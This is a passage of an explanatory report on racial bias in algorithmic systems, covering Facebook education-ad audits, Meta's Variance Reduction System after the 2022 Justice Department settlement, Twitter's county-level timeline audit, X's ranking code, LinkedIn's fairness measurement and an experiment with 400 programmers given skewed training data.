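People who want a lumber job may not want a taxi job, so *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) used two more similar opportunities, for-profit and public colleges. In the United States, Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public ones. For-profit colleges have a history of targeting minorities in their marketing, and their students tend to earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere. If Facebook's software had learned from this history, it would show for-profit college ads to more Black users even when advertisers don't ask it to.

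The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees and none was very selective. One pair was Strayer University, where 79 per cent of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7 per cent are. Both ads in a pair had the same headline and a neutral picture of a campus or logo, and ran for the same 24 hours with a budget of $50 each. The researchers used Ali and colleagues' method to build a half Black, half white audience from the voter records, and ran each pair a second time with the areas swapped.

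In all six tests, the for-profit college reached a larger share of Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In one test of the Strayer pair, the gap was 7 percentage points. Other tests used pictures of students from the colleges' own ads, which mostly showed Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. In these tests, the gap for the Strayer pair was 11 points, and the difference was significant for all three pairs. The colleges chose these pictures, which added to a skew that already existed without them.

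These tests are much easier to run than a race audit of a dating app. Each ad reached at least 1,500 people, enough for a gap of about 3 percentage points to be significant by the researchers' standard (1.64 × √(0.25 × 2 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.03). Auditors can buy an audience from Facebook, which also counts the viewers, whereas an auditor of a dating app has to recruit people who record what they see.

Imana and colleagues also ran ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52 per cent Black, compared with 44 per cent for Colorado State's. The difference in racial makeup was significant for two of the three private universities.

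Black users may be more likely to click on an ad for Strayer, perhaps because they know people who went there. The predictions could then be accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not control for every such tie. Accuracy would not necessarily make the practice lawful, because the American doctrine of disparate impact can prohibit practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever their cause or intention. The doctrine resembles indirect discrimination in European law. Once a claimant has shown the effect, the organisation has to justify the practice, and it can still lose if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less harm.

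### The 2022 settlement

Pressure on Facebook began with targeting, which advertisers control. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that they could buy housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook removed some options, and in 2019 it settled several lawsuits by ending targeting by age, gender and postcode for housing, job and credit ads. These steps did not change how Facebook delivered ads. Ali and colleagues point out that they could even make delivery matter more, because an advertiser with fewer ways to narrow an audience leaves more of the choice to the software.

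In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta in its first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, and the two sides settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. More importantly, Meta had to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users who resembled an existing audience. It also had to build a system to make the racial and sex makeup of the people who saw a housing ad closer to that of the people eligible to see it. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will", not feasibility.

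### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta launched its Variance Reduction System for US housing ads in January 2023. For each ad, the system compares two distributions of impressions, meaning showings, including repeated showings to the same person. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the showings of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

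Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios are 60 per cent white, 15 per cent Black, 15 per cent Hispanic and 10 per cent other, and an ad's delivery ratios are 75, 5, 10 and 10 per cent. The variance is ½ × (15 + 10 + 5 + 0) = 15 per cent, so 15 per cent of the showings would have to move from white users to Black and Hispanic users for the two distributions to match.

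**Estimating race.** Meta does not ask American users for their race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method relies on census figures for how common each surname is in each racial group and where each group lives. If equal numbers of Black and white Americans have a surname, and a given Black American is four times as likely as a given white American to live in a certain postcode, then someone with that surname in that postcode is Black with probability 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 per cent, leaving other groups aside. Meta assigns a person to the most likely group if its probability is at least 50 per cent.

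One in five people with this name and postcode would then count as Black by mistake. Such errors can hide skewed delivery. If an eligible audience is half Black and half white, and 65 per cent of an ad's showings go to Black users, the true variance is 15 per cent. If the method mislabels a fifth of each group, Meta will count 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 35 = 59 per cent of the showings as going to Black users. The eligible audience will still appear evenly split, so the measured variance will be 9 per cent, and the ad will pass a 10 per cent limit that it should have failed.

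**Adding noise.** Meta does not keep the estimates for individual users. The system estimates the racial make-up of each batch of impressions and adds random noise to the counts, a form of differential privacy, so that nobody can work backwards from the totals to one person's estimated race. The noise matters most early in an ad's run. Meta's public papers give neither the batch size nor the amount of noise, but suppose each batch has 100 impressions and the typical error is 10. The first count would be off by about 10 per cent of the batch. After 100 batches the errors would have partly cancelled out, leaving a typical error of 100 in 10,000 impressions, or 1 per cent.

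**Adjusting bids.** Meta's technical paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), describes a program that makes the correction in the auction. Each time a housing ad could appear, the program decides whether to raise the ad's bid. In the earlier example, the ad was worth 4 cents for the second user and lost to a rival worth 5. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 makes the ad worth 6 cents, so it wins. Meta also tested a version that lowers bids for users it does not want to favour.

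The program's inputs are a numerical summary of the user, learned from behaviour such as clicks on ads, and the direction of each group's current gap. It never receives the user's race. During training, Meta scored the program on whole batches, adding points for impressions that went to under-served groups and subtracting points for those that went to over-served ones. From many such scores, the program learned which summaries to favour. One program handles gender and another handles estimated race, and if their outputs conflict, the system does not raise the bid.

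In a two-week live test, the proportion of housing ads with a racial variance above 10 per cent fell by 54 per cent when the system could both raise and lower bids, and by 30 per cent when it could only raise them. For gender, the reductions were 76 and 54 per cent.

This success is also strong evidence that ordinary behaviour on Facebook is a proxy for race, or at least for race as estimated from name and address. Meta had excluded from the summaries any input that directly contained or derived from race. If the summaries had carried no information about race, the program would have had no good way to identify users in an under-served group. The claim that likes on a dating app are also a proxy for race is still an inference.

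### Targets and reported results

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The targets took full effect at the end of 2023, and the consulting firm Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, checks compliance every four months. The table compares the targets with the results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

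| Share of housing ads with | Target, 300 or more impressions | Reported | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Racial variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Sex variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point, but this is limited confirmation because Guidehouse used totals that Meta had supplied. It tested the method on artificial data and could not check who had actually seen the ads. In that test, raising the probability required to assign someone to a race from 50 to 60 per cent changed coverage at the 10 per cent limit by only about two points. This comparison is between two sets of estimates, so it does not show how often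 either is wrong about people's actual race.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies gaps in the targets. They count impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Upturn (2025), an American research and advocacy group, makes the same criticism. The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta may leave 19 per cent of the larger ads above the 10 per cent limit for race. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the biggest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all impressions. Meta could therefore in principle meet the target while most impressions went uncorrected. There is no evidence that it has done so, but the published reports would not reveal it.

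The baseline is also limited because the system compares an ad's viewers with its eligible audience, which the advertiser still helps to define. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white town, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and the system will keep the ad's viewers mostly white too.

### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues then tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the correction on, and once without that label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each version ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure differences in delivery by race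 and half by gender.

With the correction, racial variance fell from above 10 per cent in all 18 tests to below 10 per cent in all 18, and below 5 per cent in 15 of them. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 tests.

The racial result depends on a baseline that the researchers had to estimate, because Meta does not publish the eligible ratio for an ad. They used the average delivery of the corrected ads, which was 42 per cent Black, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. A separate check makes the result more believable. When the researchers uploaded each group's list by itself, Facebook matched more white voters than Black voters to accounts, and the matched audience was 43 per cent Black. The delivery of the corrected ads was evidently close to the racial mix of the available audience.

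Under the correction, ads with the housing label reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 per cent more. Because the budget was fixed, these two figures largely measure the same effect. The system probably gives up some showings the ad could have won cheaply and buys more expensive ones instead. The paired ads went to different samples of voters so that they wouldn't bid against each other, which means some of the difference could come from chance or from rival advertisers. Anything else Meta changes when an advertiser declares a housing ad would also be counted as an effect of the correction.

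In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, which normally reached mostly Black women, both groups being compared (Black and white users, or women and men) saw the ad less often. This is called levelling down, where the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing. If the ad is for a vacant flat, fewer people of any race hear about it. The targets allow this because they don't require an ad to keep reaching the same number of people.

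Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*), although the settlement covered only housing. The extension, for which no court was enforcing a target, seems to have done little. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was 43 to 44 per cent Black when declared as a housing ad, 55 to 60 per cent Black when declared as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65 per cent Black with no label. The test used one ad with three repetitions per label, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the variance for job and credit ads stayed above 10 per cent every time.

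Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, dividing the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did with the same money, so at least part of the loss in reach comes from the way Meta built the correction. Ordinary advertisers could not use this method themselves because they do not know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes. That would require setting budgets explicitly by race, whereas Meta's system avoids using race at the level of the individual user. Meta may have accepted some inefficiency for this reason because it was worried about lawsuits.

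### After the settlement

The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced whether the system is still running. Meta promised in December 2023 to post further compliance reports alongside Austin's account, but that page shows no later update. The Justice Department's page on the case lists no report after December 2024, but the department last updated it in January 2025, so Meta may have submitted more reports since then.

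In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review existing court settlements that relied on it. The complaint against Meta alleged disparate impact, but it also alleged intentional discrimination, claiming that Meta designed its algorithms to use protected characteristics. The order does not affect claims of intentional discrimination.

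An executive order also cannot repeal a statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department is no longer likely to bring them, but private groups still can. The department could negotiate numerical targets and have a reviewer check them for years. A private claimant would first have to prove the skew from outside the company, with methods like those of Ali and colleagues, and then persuade a court to order something similar. It is unknown whether the executive order had any effect on Meta's system before June 2026.

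In the Netherlands, the Institute that had advised Breeze ruled against Meta in February 2025 over job ads on Facebook. Global Witness, a campaign group, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, had brought the complaint. The Institute found indirect discrimination by gender and did not rule on race. Facebook shows every advertiser how many men and women saw an ad, so anyone who buys an ad can check for a gender gap. A test for race like Ali and colleagues' requires a public list of people's races and addresses, and the Netherlands has no equivalent of North Carolina's voter records.

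## Twitter: an audit of the home timeline without data on race

Twitter (now X) had no data on its users' race when its own researchers checked whether its ranking software gave Black or white users more visibility. Facebook's outside auditors had used voter records that stated each person's race. Without such records, *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,099 US counties to see whether people who posted from counties with more Black or more white residents were more visible. Five of the paper's six authors worked for Twitter, and the sixth was a paid consultant to the company.

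### Measuring visibility

The home timeline is the stream of posts that users see when they open the app. Twitter's software chose and ordered these posts unless a user opted out. The audit covered the tens of millions of users in the United States who posted at least once between 1 and 9 September 2021. The researchers assigned each user to the county where that person had logged in most often during two weeks of August, and took each county's racial make-up from census data.

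An author got an impression when at least half of a post stayed on a reader's screen for half a second. The researchers counted repeat impressions from the same reader once, and they counted only readers who used the ranked timeline. People with many followers or many posts collect more impressions under any ranking, so the researchers divided by both:

Normalised impressions = unique impressions ÷ ((1 + posts) × (1 + followers))

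They called a user "amplified" if this figure was above the median for US users. Suppose two people each post three times. One has 99 followers and gets 60 impressions, so their figure is 60 ÷ (4 × 100) = 0.15. The other has 499 followers and gets 200 impressions, so their figure is 200 ÷ (4 × 500) = 0.10. If the median is 0.12, the first person is amplified and the second is not, even though the second got more than three times as many impressions.

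Half of all users are amplified by definition. The audit assumes that without bias the share would be the same in every county.

### Two readings of the same result

For each racial group, the researchers fitted a straight line to predict a county's share of amplified users from the group's share of the county's population. They did this once with all counties weighted equally and once with counties weighted by their number of Twitter users.

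| Group's share of population | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, weighted | 0.0524 | 0.0322 to 0.0726 | 0.8% |
| Black, unweighted | 0.0593 | 0.0358 to 0.0827 | 0.8% |
| White, weighted | −0.1451 | −0.1609 to −0.1294 | 9.5% |
| White, unweighted | −0.0660 | −0.0862 to −0.0458 | 1.3% |

By the weighted figures, the share of amplified users would be about 2 percentage points higher in a county that is 50 per cent Black than in one that is 10 per cent Black (0.4 × 0.0524 ≈ 0.021). It would be about 6 points lower in a county that is 90 per cent white than in one that is 50 per cent white.

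The paper's text says that the size of the Black population "is not significantly associated" with normalised impressions, but its table shows a positive association that is significant by the usual standard, with both confidence intervals entirely above zero. A misprint in the intervals is unlikely, because they fit the number of counties and the variation explained. The authors may have meant that the association is too small to matter, but they call the white association significant, and without weights that association is hardly any larger than the Black one.

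The intervals may be too narrow. They were calculated as if each county were independent evidence, although neighbouring counties tend to resemble each other. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can matter. When the researchers pooled hourly snapshots of videos, the gap in reach between the two sides of the Israel–Palestine debate had a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷, which seemed to rule out chance. When they compared accounts instead, the p-value was 0.81 and the gap nearly vanished. Twitter's intervals for the Black population would have to be about two and a half times as wide to include zero.

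Neither reading gives any sign that authors in counties with a larger Black population were less visible.

Belli and colleagues also split the counties at the median for each group and compared how the share of amplified users was distributed in each half. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distributions differed by 0.17 for the Black split and 0.19 for the white split. With this many counties and a histogram of 50 bars, two random halves would differ by up to about 0.10, so the differences are probably real. But the measure doesn't show which half was more visible. The means the paper lists for each half, such as 30.38 and 31.60, are the average numbers of counties per bar (50 × 30.38 = 1,519 counties), not levels of visibility.

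### From counties to people

A pattern among counties need not hold for the people who live in them. In this invented example, each county has 100 users:

| | County with 10 Black users | County with 50 Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified Black users | 4 of 10 (40%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| Amplified white users | 45 of 90 (50%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| All amplified users | 49 of 100 | 51 of 100 |

The county with more Black users has more amplified users, and the slope between the two counties is 0.05, almost exactly what the audit found. But within each county, Black users are 10 percentage points less likely than white users to be amplified. The audit's result is therefore compatible with a substantial disadvantage for Black authors, an advantage, or no difference. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group averages the ecological fallacy.

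In the example, everyone in the second county is more visible, perhaps because it is a city, where more happens that people elsewhere want to read about. Belli and colleagues name the difference between city and countryside as a plausible confounder but did not control for it. The white coefficient more than doubles when counties with many users are given more weight, so the pattern evidently differs between large and small places. The researchers published their county data, so anyone can add a measure of how urban each county is and rerun the regression.

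Each area on Ali and colleagues' Facebook lists contained voters of only one race, but most counties are mixed. A county's Twitter users may also differ in race from its residents, and some people log in from a county where they don't live. The Twitter audit excluded 120 counties because no users could be matched to them, and 90 of these were in the half of counties with larger Black population shares.

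### What dividing by followers hides

The measure takes each author's follower count as given. Suppose two authors write equally good posts, but one has 499 followers and the other has 999 because readers or Twitter's follow suggestions favoured the second. If each posts three times, and the first gets 200 impressions and the second gets 400, both score 0.10. The audit would treat them as equal even though the second reaches twice as many readers.

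Race affects who gains connections on LinkedIn. For *LinkedOut?*, Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2024) created more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles and varied race only through AI-generated photos. Users were 13 per cent less likely to accept a connection request from a Black profile than from a white one. The researchers then gave Black and white profiles the same networks, asked their contacts for career advice, and found no direct discrimination in the answers. The disadvantage arose while the profiles were building their networks, the stage that Twitter's measure divides out. Following someone on Twitter usually needs no permission, so the effect there could be smaller or larger.

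Suggestions of whom to follow can widen or narrow such a gap, as in the simulations on Tuenti's network. The Twitter audit left out exposure from "Who to Follow" suggestions, and its nine days of data could not show how small differences in visibility turn into different numbers of followers over years.

Twitter could have isolated the effect of its ranking more directly, because it kept a small random group of users on an unranked timeline. An earlier study with two of the same authors used such an experiment, with about 2 million users on a reverse-chronological feed. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the study found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. A similar comparison by county would have shown how ranking changed exposure for the same accounts with the same followers. The race audit counted only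 readers with ranked timelines, so a low score could mean that the software demoted someone's posts or that the person's followers rarely opened the app.

### How the ranking has changed since

X now ranks posts with a very different system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the changes through the company's published code. X sells a blue badge by subscription, and in 2023 the software multiplied badge holders' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies these boosts, but the ranking model still receives the badge as an input. If one racial group buys fewer subscriptions than another, either version could affect its visibility, though nobody has published figures on this.

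The 2025 code can also attach labels from Grok, X's language model, to each post. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of "spam" or "low quality" in the release. An outsider could not tell from the code whether Grok applied such labels more often to posts by Black authors. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the running system depends on something X has withheld, including the ranking models and the 30 weights that turn predicted likes, replies and other reactions into a score.

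In January 2026 X published a new system. X (2026) says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and that a model based on Grok learns what is relevant from each user's past likes, replies and shares. Like collaborative filtering on a dating app, such a model could learn a racial pattern from users' behaviour without a race field. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, similarly argues that political preferences once visible in the code are now inside the trained model. A release in May 2026 added a small pre-trained model that anyone can run, but testing it would not show how the full model ranks people.

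Neither Twitter nor X appears to have repeated the race audit.

### Race measurements at LinkedIn

No audit of racial bias in a social feed or in friend suggestions appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of two other ranking systems at LinkedIn. It describes how the company measures racial gaps although only about 6 per cent of its US members have stated their race. LinkedIn estimates the probability of each race from a member's name and location, as Meta does, and encrypts the data so that no team sees a member's identity, estimated race and results together.

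One test of a system that ranks members compared people in neighbouring places on a list. If the person in third place has a relevance of 0.5 and the person in fourth place has 0.7, the system has put them in the wrong order. If this happens regularly when the lower person belongs to a particular group, the system is under-ranking that group. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and found no significant under- or over-ranking in the top six places.

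The other test checked whether a system that recommends items, apparently jobs, served all viewers equally well. The researchers scored how closely each list matched the ideal order and compared the scores across six racial groups. The groups' 96 per cent confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn recorded no significant disparity.

These results suggest that there are no large gaps, but both tests could miss smaller ones. Combining three groups can hide opposite errors, for example if the system ranks Black members too low and Hispanic members too high. Uncertain race estimates can also hide part of a gap, as at Meta. Checking only whether intervals overlap can miss a gap too. If two groups score 0.50 and 0.55, each with a margin of 0.03, the intervals overlap, but the difference of 0.05 is larger than the margin for that difference, 0.042 (√(0.03² + 0.03²)). If relevance depends on how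 viewers responded, a system that copies their racial preferences will pass the first test.

Every group in the second test scored below 80 per cent of the average for the system's full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because they had to exclude members outside the United States and in some states, so those tested may not be typical.

LinkedIn users have run informal experiments on the feed itself. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* describes how Cass Cooper, a Black writer, changed her profile to look like a white man's and found that her posts reached far fewer people. Her posts did even worse when she posed as a Black man. Other users who changed their profiles saw no meaningful difference. These tests have the same weakness as changing the race label on Hinge, because posts, timing and readers' reactions vary too. Social Media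 Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* reports that Sakshi Jain, who co-wrote the LinkedIn study, said the feed does not use race, age or gender as a signal. The feed could still use proxies for them, although Jain added that LinkedIn had tested a number of the posts and found that demographic information did not influence their distribution.

A study design used on Bluesky, another social network, could remove the differences in content. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) collected 64,853 sets of posts with identical text and compared where the copies ranked on the same feed. If the auditor knew each author's race, the same method would show whether a feed ranks a Black author's copy lower than a white author's. Earlier likes and follower numbers could still differ, so the auditor would have to match authors on those as well.

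### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders can test some effects of X's ranking without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an independent experiment that switched users between the ranked and chronological feeds. Researchers auditing for racial bias could do the same and record whose posts appeared in each feed, but they would need to know the race of thousands of authors.

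The main change in access to platforms' data is in Europe, where the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X's terms had banned researchers from collecting data independently, and X charged commercial customers $5,000 a month for access. Law360 reports that the United States has said it will join Elon Musk's legal challenge to the fine.

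In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to data and to stop prohibiting them by contract from scraping public data. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan, which puts the deadline in January 2027. Such access can still leave out the people an audit most needs to include. When Bekavac and Palmieri compared Meta's research library with what users saw on Instagram, a minimum follower count alone excluded 49 per cent of the posts. If a platform limited how many followers a group's members gained, many of them could fall below such a minimum and be missing from the data.

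Separate EU rules from 2025 let approved researchers request platforms' internal data to study risks within the EU. In May 2026, the Commission was still helping to launch the first requests. Osoba and colleagues point out that European countries have no shared definition of ethnicity comparable to the US census categories, so a European researcher with full access to X's records would still lack the county-by-county figures that Twitter's staff used in 2021.

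## An experiment on 400 programmers: biased data or biased developers

The audits of Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn measured what ranking software did, but they could not show whether other developers would have built fairer software from the same data. In 2019, researchers at Columbia University began an experiment that partly tests this. About 400 engineers wrote programs for the same task, some using representative data and others using data skewed against women. The skewed data caused most of the bias in the programs, and the researchers found no sign that women or minority engineers wrote less biased ones. But the researchers set each engineer's goal, and critics of the industry are at least as worried about who sets the goals.

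### The argument from who builds the software

West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) argue against uniform teams in *Discriminating Systems*, a report for the AI Now Institute at New York University. They say that a handful of companies and elite university laboratories develop almost all large AI systems, and that in Western countries their staff are mostly white, affluent and male. The groups that face discrimination in those workplaces are also the ones harmed by bias in the products. West and colleagues therefore call the two "versions of the same problem", and argue that a company cannot deal with bias in its systems without also changing its workforce.

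Critics of dating apps make a similar argument. Mel Monier, who co-wrote the University of Michigan study of 20 Black women, argues that because the tech field centres whiteness and masculinity, its products "inherently also center whiteness and masculinity", according to DatingNews. Williams thinks designers build the apps around white users, and the University of Michigan's Bowman Center quotes her as saying that "the dating apps are only giving us what they think we want". Coffee Meets Bagel made an assumption about what users want when it took "no preference" to mean that a user probably leaned towards their own ethnic group.

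West and colleagues support their case with workforce figures from 2018 and 2019. Black employees made up 2.5 per cent of Google's workforce and 4 per cent of Facebook's and Microsoft's. Women held 15 per cent of AI research jobs at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google, and made up 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences. These shares may have changed since. The racial figures also cover whole companies, not just AI staff, so they do not show how many Black engineers worked on any ranking system.

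### Prejudice, blind spots, goals and complaints

A team's makeup could affect its software in several ways, and testing each requires different evidence. One possibility is that developers are prejudiced, knowingly or not, and write that prejudice into the code, for example by keeping a feature that ranks one group lower. If this is common, developers who score low on tests of prejudice should write less biased programs than other developers given the same data.

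An unprejudiced team can still miss failures when it tests a product. West and colleagues mention image recognition software that miscategorised Black faces and a face check at Uber that did not work for transgender drivers. Developers who test a product only on themselves and their colleagues can easily miss such failures. If each tester has a 4 per cent chance of being Black, a group of ten has no Black member about two thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). A more diverse team would reduce this risk, and so would requiring every team to test its product on each racial group.

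Someone also has to choose what the software maximises. On the imaginary dating app from the worked example, ranking by general popularity produced more total matches than random display but gave group B no exposure. A team that looked only at the total would launch that ranking, but might not if it counted matches and exposure for each group. Minority developers may be more likely to ask for counts by group, but they need enough influence over managers and investors to get them.

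After launch, somebody has to notice that something is wrong. Breeze's users complained about their suggestions, and a company with more minority staff using its own app might have heard such complaints sooner. But staff who see only their own suggestions would struggle to spot a pattern, as other users do, because a few profiles are weak evidence of one.

Prejudiced engineers are only part of the proponents' argument. In a CNBC story about possible racial bias at Twitter, which the AI Now Institute quotes, Sarah Myers West said that algorithmic discrimination is about "much more than just bias on the part of engineers". An experiment that compares individual engineers can therefore refute only that part of the argument.

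### Four groups and one task

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked each engineer to write a program that predicts people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers trained their programs on records from an international OECD survey of adult skills. They then applied the programs to 20,000 other people whose real test scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions in total.

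About 80 per cent of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. They had an average of 1.2 years of work experience, and 31 per cent had already been software engineers at a household-name company. The others were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years of experience. Cowgill and colleagues recruited 60 freelancers online and describe them as 20 per cent of the sample, although 60 is 15 per cent of 400.

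The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

| Training data | Extra help | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from less scatter |
| Skewed | The reminder and a short technical guide | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

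Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed data in the public registration of *Biased Programmers?* as a "dataset of convenience" with realistic sample-selection bias against women. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all women score 300 and half score 200, and that men score the same. The training data contain equal numbers of high- and low-scoring men, but three low-scoring women for every high-scoring one. The women in the data then average 225 instead of 250, and a program that learns from them will underrate women by about 25 points.

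An engineer who knew the true proportions could bring the average back to 250 by counting each high-scoring woman three times. The technical guide explained how to correct skewed samples, drawing on methods such as giving some records more weight and creating artificial examples of a scarce group.

Engineers had a reason to make such corrections because accuracy on a representative group determined the students' grades and the freelancers' bonuses. The researchers randomly varied the rewards within each of the four groups. Some students needed higher accuracy than others to pass, and some earned more extra credit for the same improvement.

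Because the researchers knew everyone's real score, they could check whether a program underrated women. They also audited the programs with pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. If a program predicted 262 for the man and 255 for the woman, gender alone accounted for the 7-point difference.

### Better data also changed how hard people worked

Representative data reduced bias, and Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. This is the experiment's best-supported result, because the researchers assigned the data to programmers at random. The four-page summary of the study does not give the size of the reduction.

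A third of the benefit of representative data came from the engineers' extra effort, and the rest came from the data themselves. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues' explanation is that engineers with poor data gain little from each extra hour of work on the program, so they stop earlier.

The finding makes it harder to blame only the data or only the developers, because part of the data's effect depended on what the developers did. It also suggests that when a company has poor data about a minority, its developers may work less carefully on predictions for that group, even if they have nothing against it.

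### Who wrote the less biased programs?

Cowgill and colleagues compared engineers by gender, race and score on an implicit association test. This test measures how quickly people link pairs of ideas, in this case men or women with careers. They found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers with low implicit bias wrote less biased or discriminatory code.

This result counts against the idea that developers' own prejudice causes much of the bias, but it is weaker evidence than the result on data, because researchers can assign data at random but not gender or race. Women on a machine-learning course may differ from the men in training or experience. The sample was also much better suited to comparing men and women than to comparing racial groups. Women made up 29 per cent of the engineers, but only about 5 per cent were Black or Latino. The rest were 52 per cent East Asian,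 28 per cent white and 15 per cent Indian.

Five per cent of 400 is about 20 people. Suppose the bias of individual programs typically varies by 10 points (one standard deviation). By the statistical standard used earlier for the dating-app audit, a comparison of all the women with all the men could detect an average difference of about 3 points:

2.8 × 10 × √(1/116 + 1/284) ≈ 3.1

For Black and Latino engineers against everyone else, the difference would have to be twice as large:

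2.8 × 10 × √(1/20 + 1/380) ≈ 6.4

Black and Latino engineers could therefore have written somewhat less biased programs without the experiment detecting it. The summary does not define "minority" either. Two thirds of the sample were East Asian or Indian, so the word might cover most of the engineers or only a few.

The engineers' backgrounds did matter in another way. People in the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, and this was particularly true of gender. Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging their predictions corrected less. If two programs each typically miss by 40 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two misses by about 35 points:

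40 × √((1 + 0.5) ÷ 2) ≈ 34.6

If the errors are uncorrelated, as Cowgill and colleagues say of averages across gender, the typical miss falls to 28 points:

40 × √((1 + 0) ÷ 2) ≈ 28.3

This is evidence for mixed teams, but it concerns accuracy more than fairness. Averaging predictions removes only the errors on which the programs differ. If a man's program and a woman's program both underrate female applicants by 10 points, so does their average. The gain also depends on people building separate programs and combining the predictions, but members of a team often work on one program and may talk each other into the same mistake. The public part of the study's registration lists a comparison of men with other engineers but nothing about correlated errors, so the researchers may not have set out to test for this pattern.

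Some press coverage turned the finding into a ranking of engineers. VentureBeat's original headline, still visible in the article's web address, claimed that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias. VentureBeat later corrected the headline and text because it had misinterpreted the paper. According to the corrected version, individual engineers were "more or less equally biased" whatever their race, gender or ethnicity. Men's errors resembled one another but were not larger, and the paper did not single out white men.

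### Reminders and technical guidance

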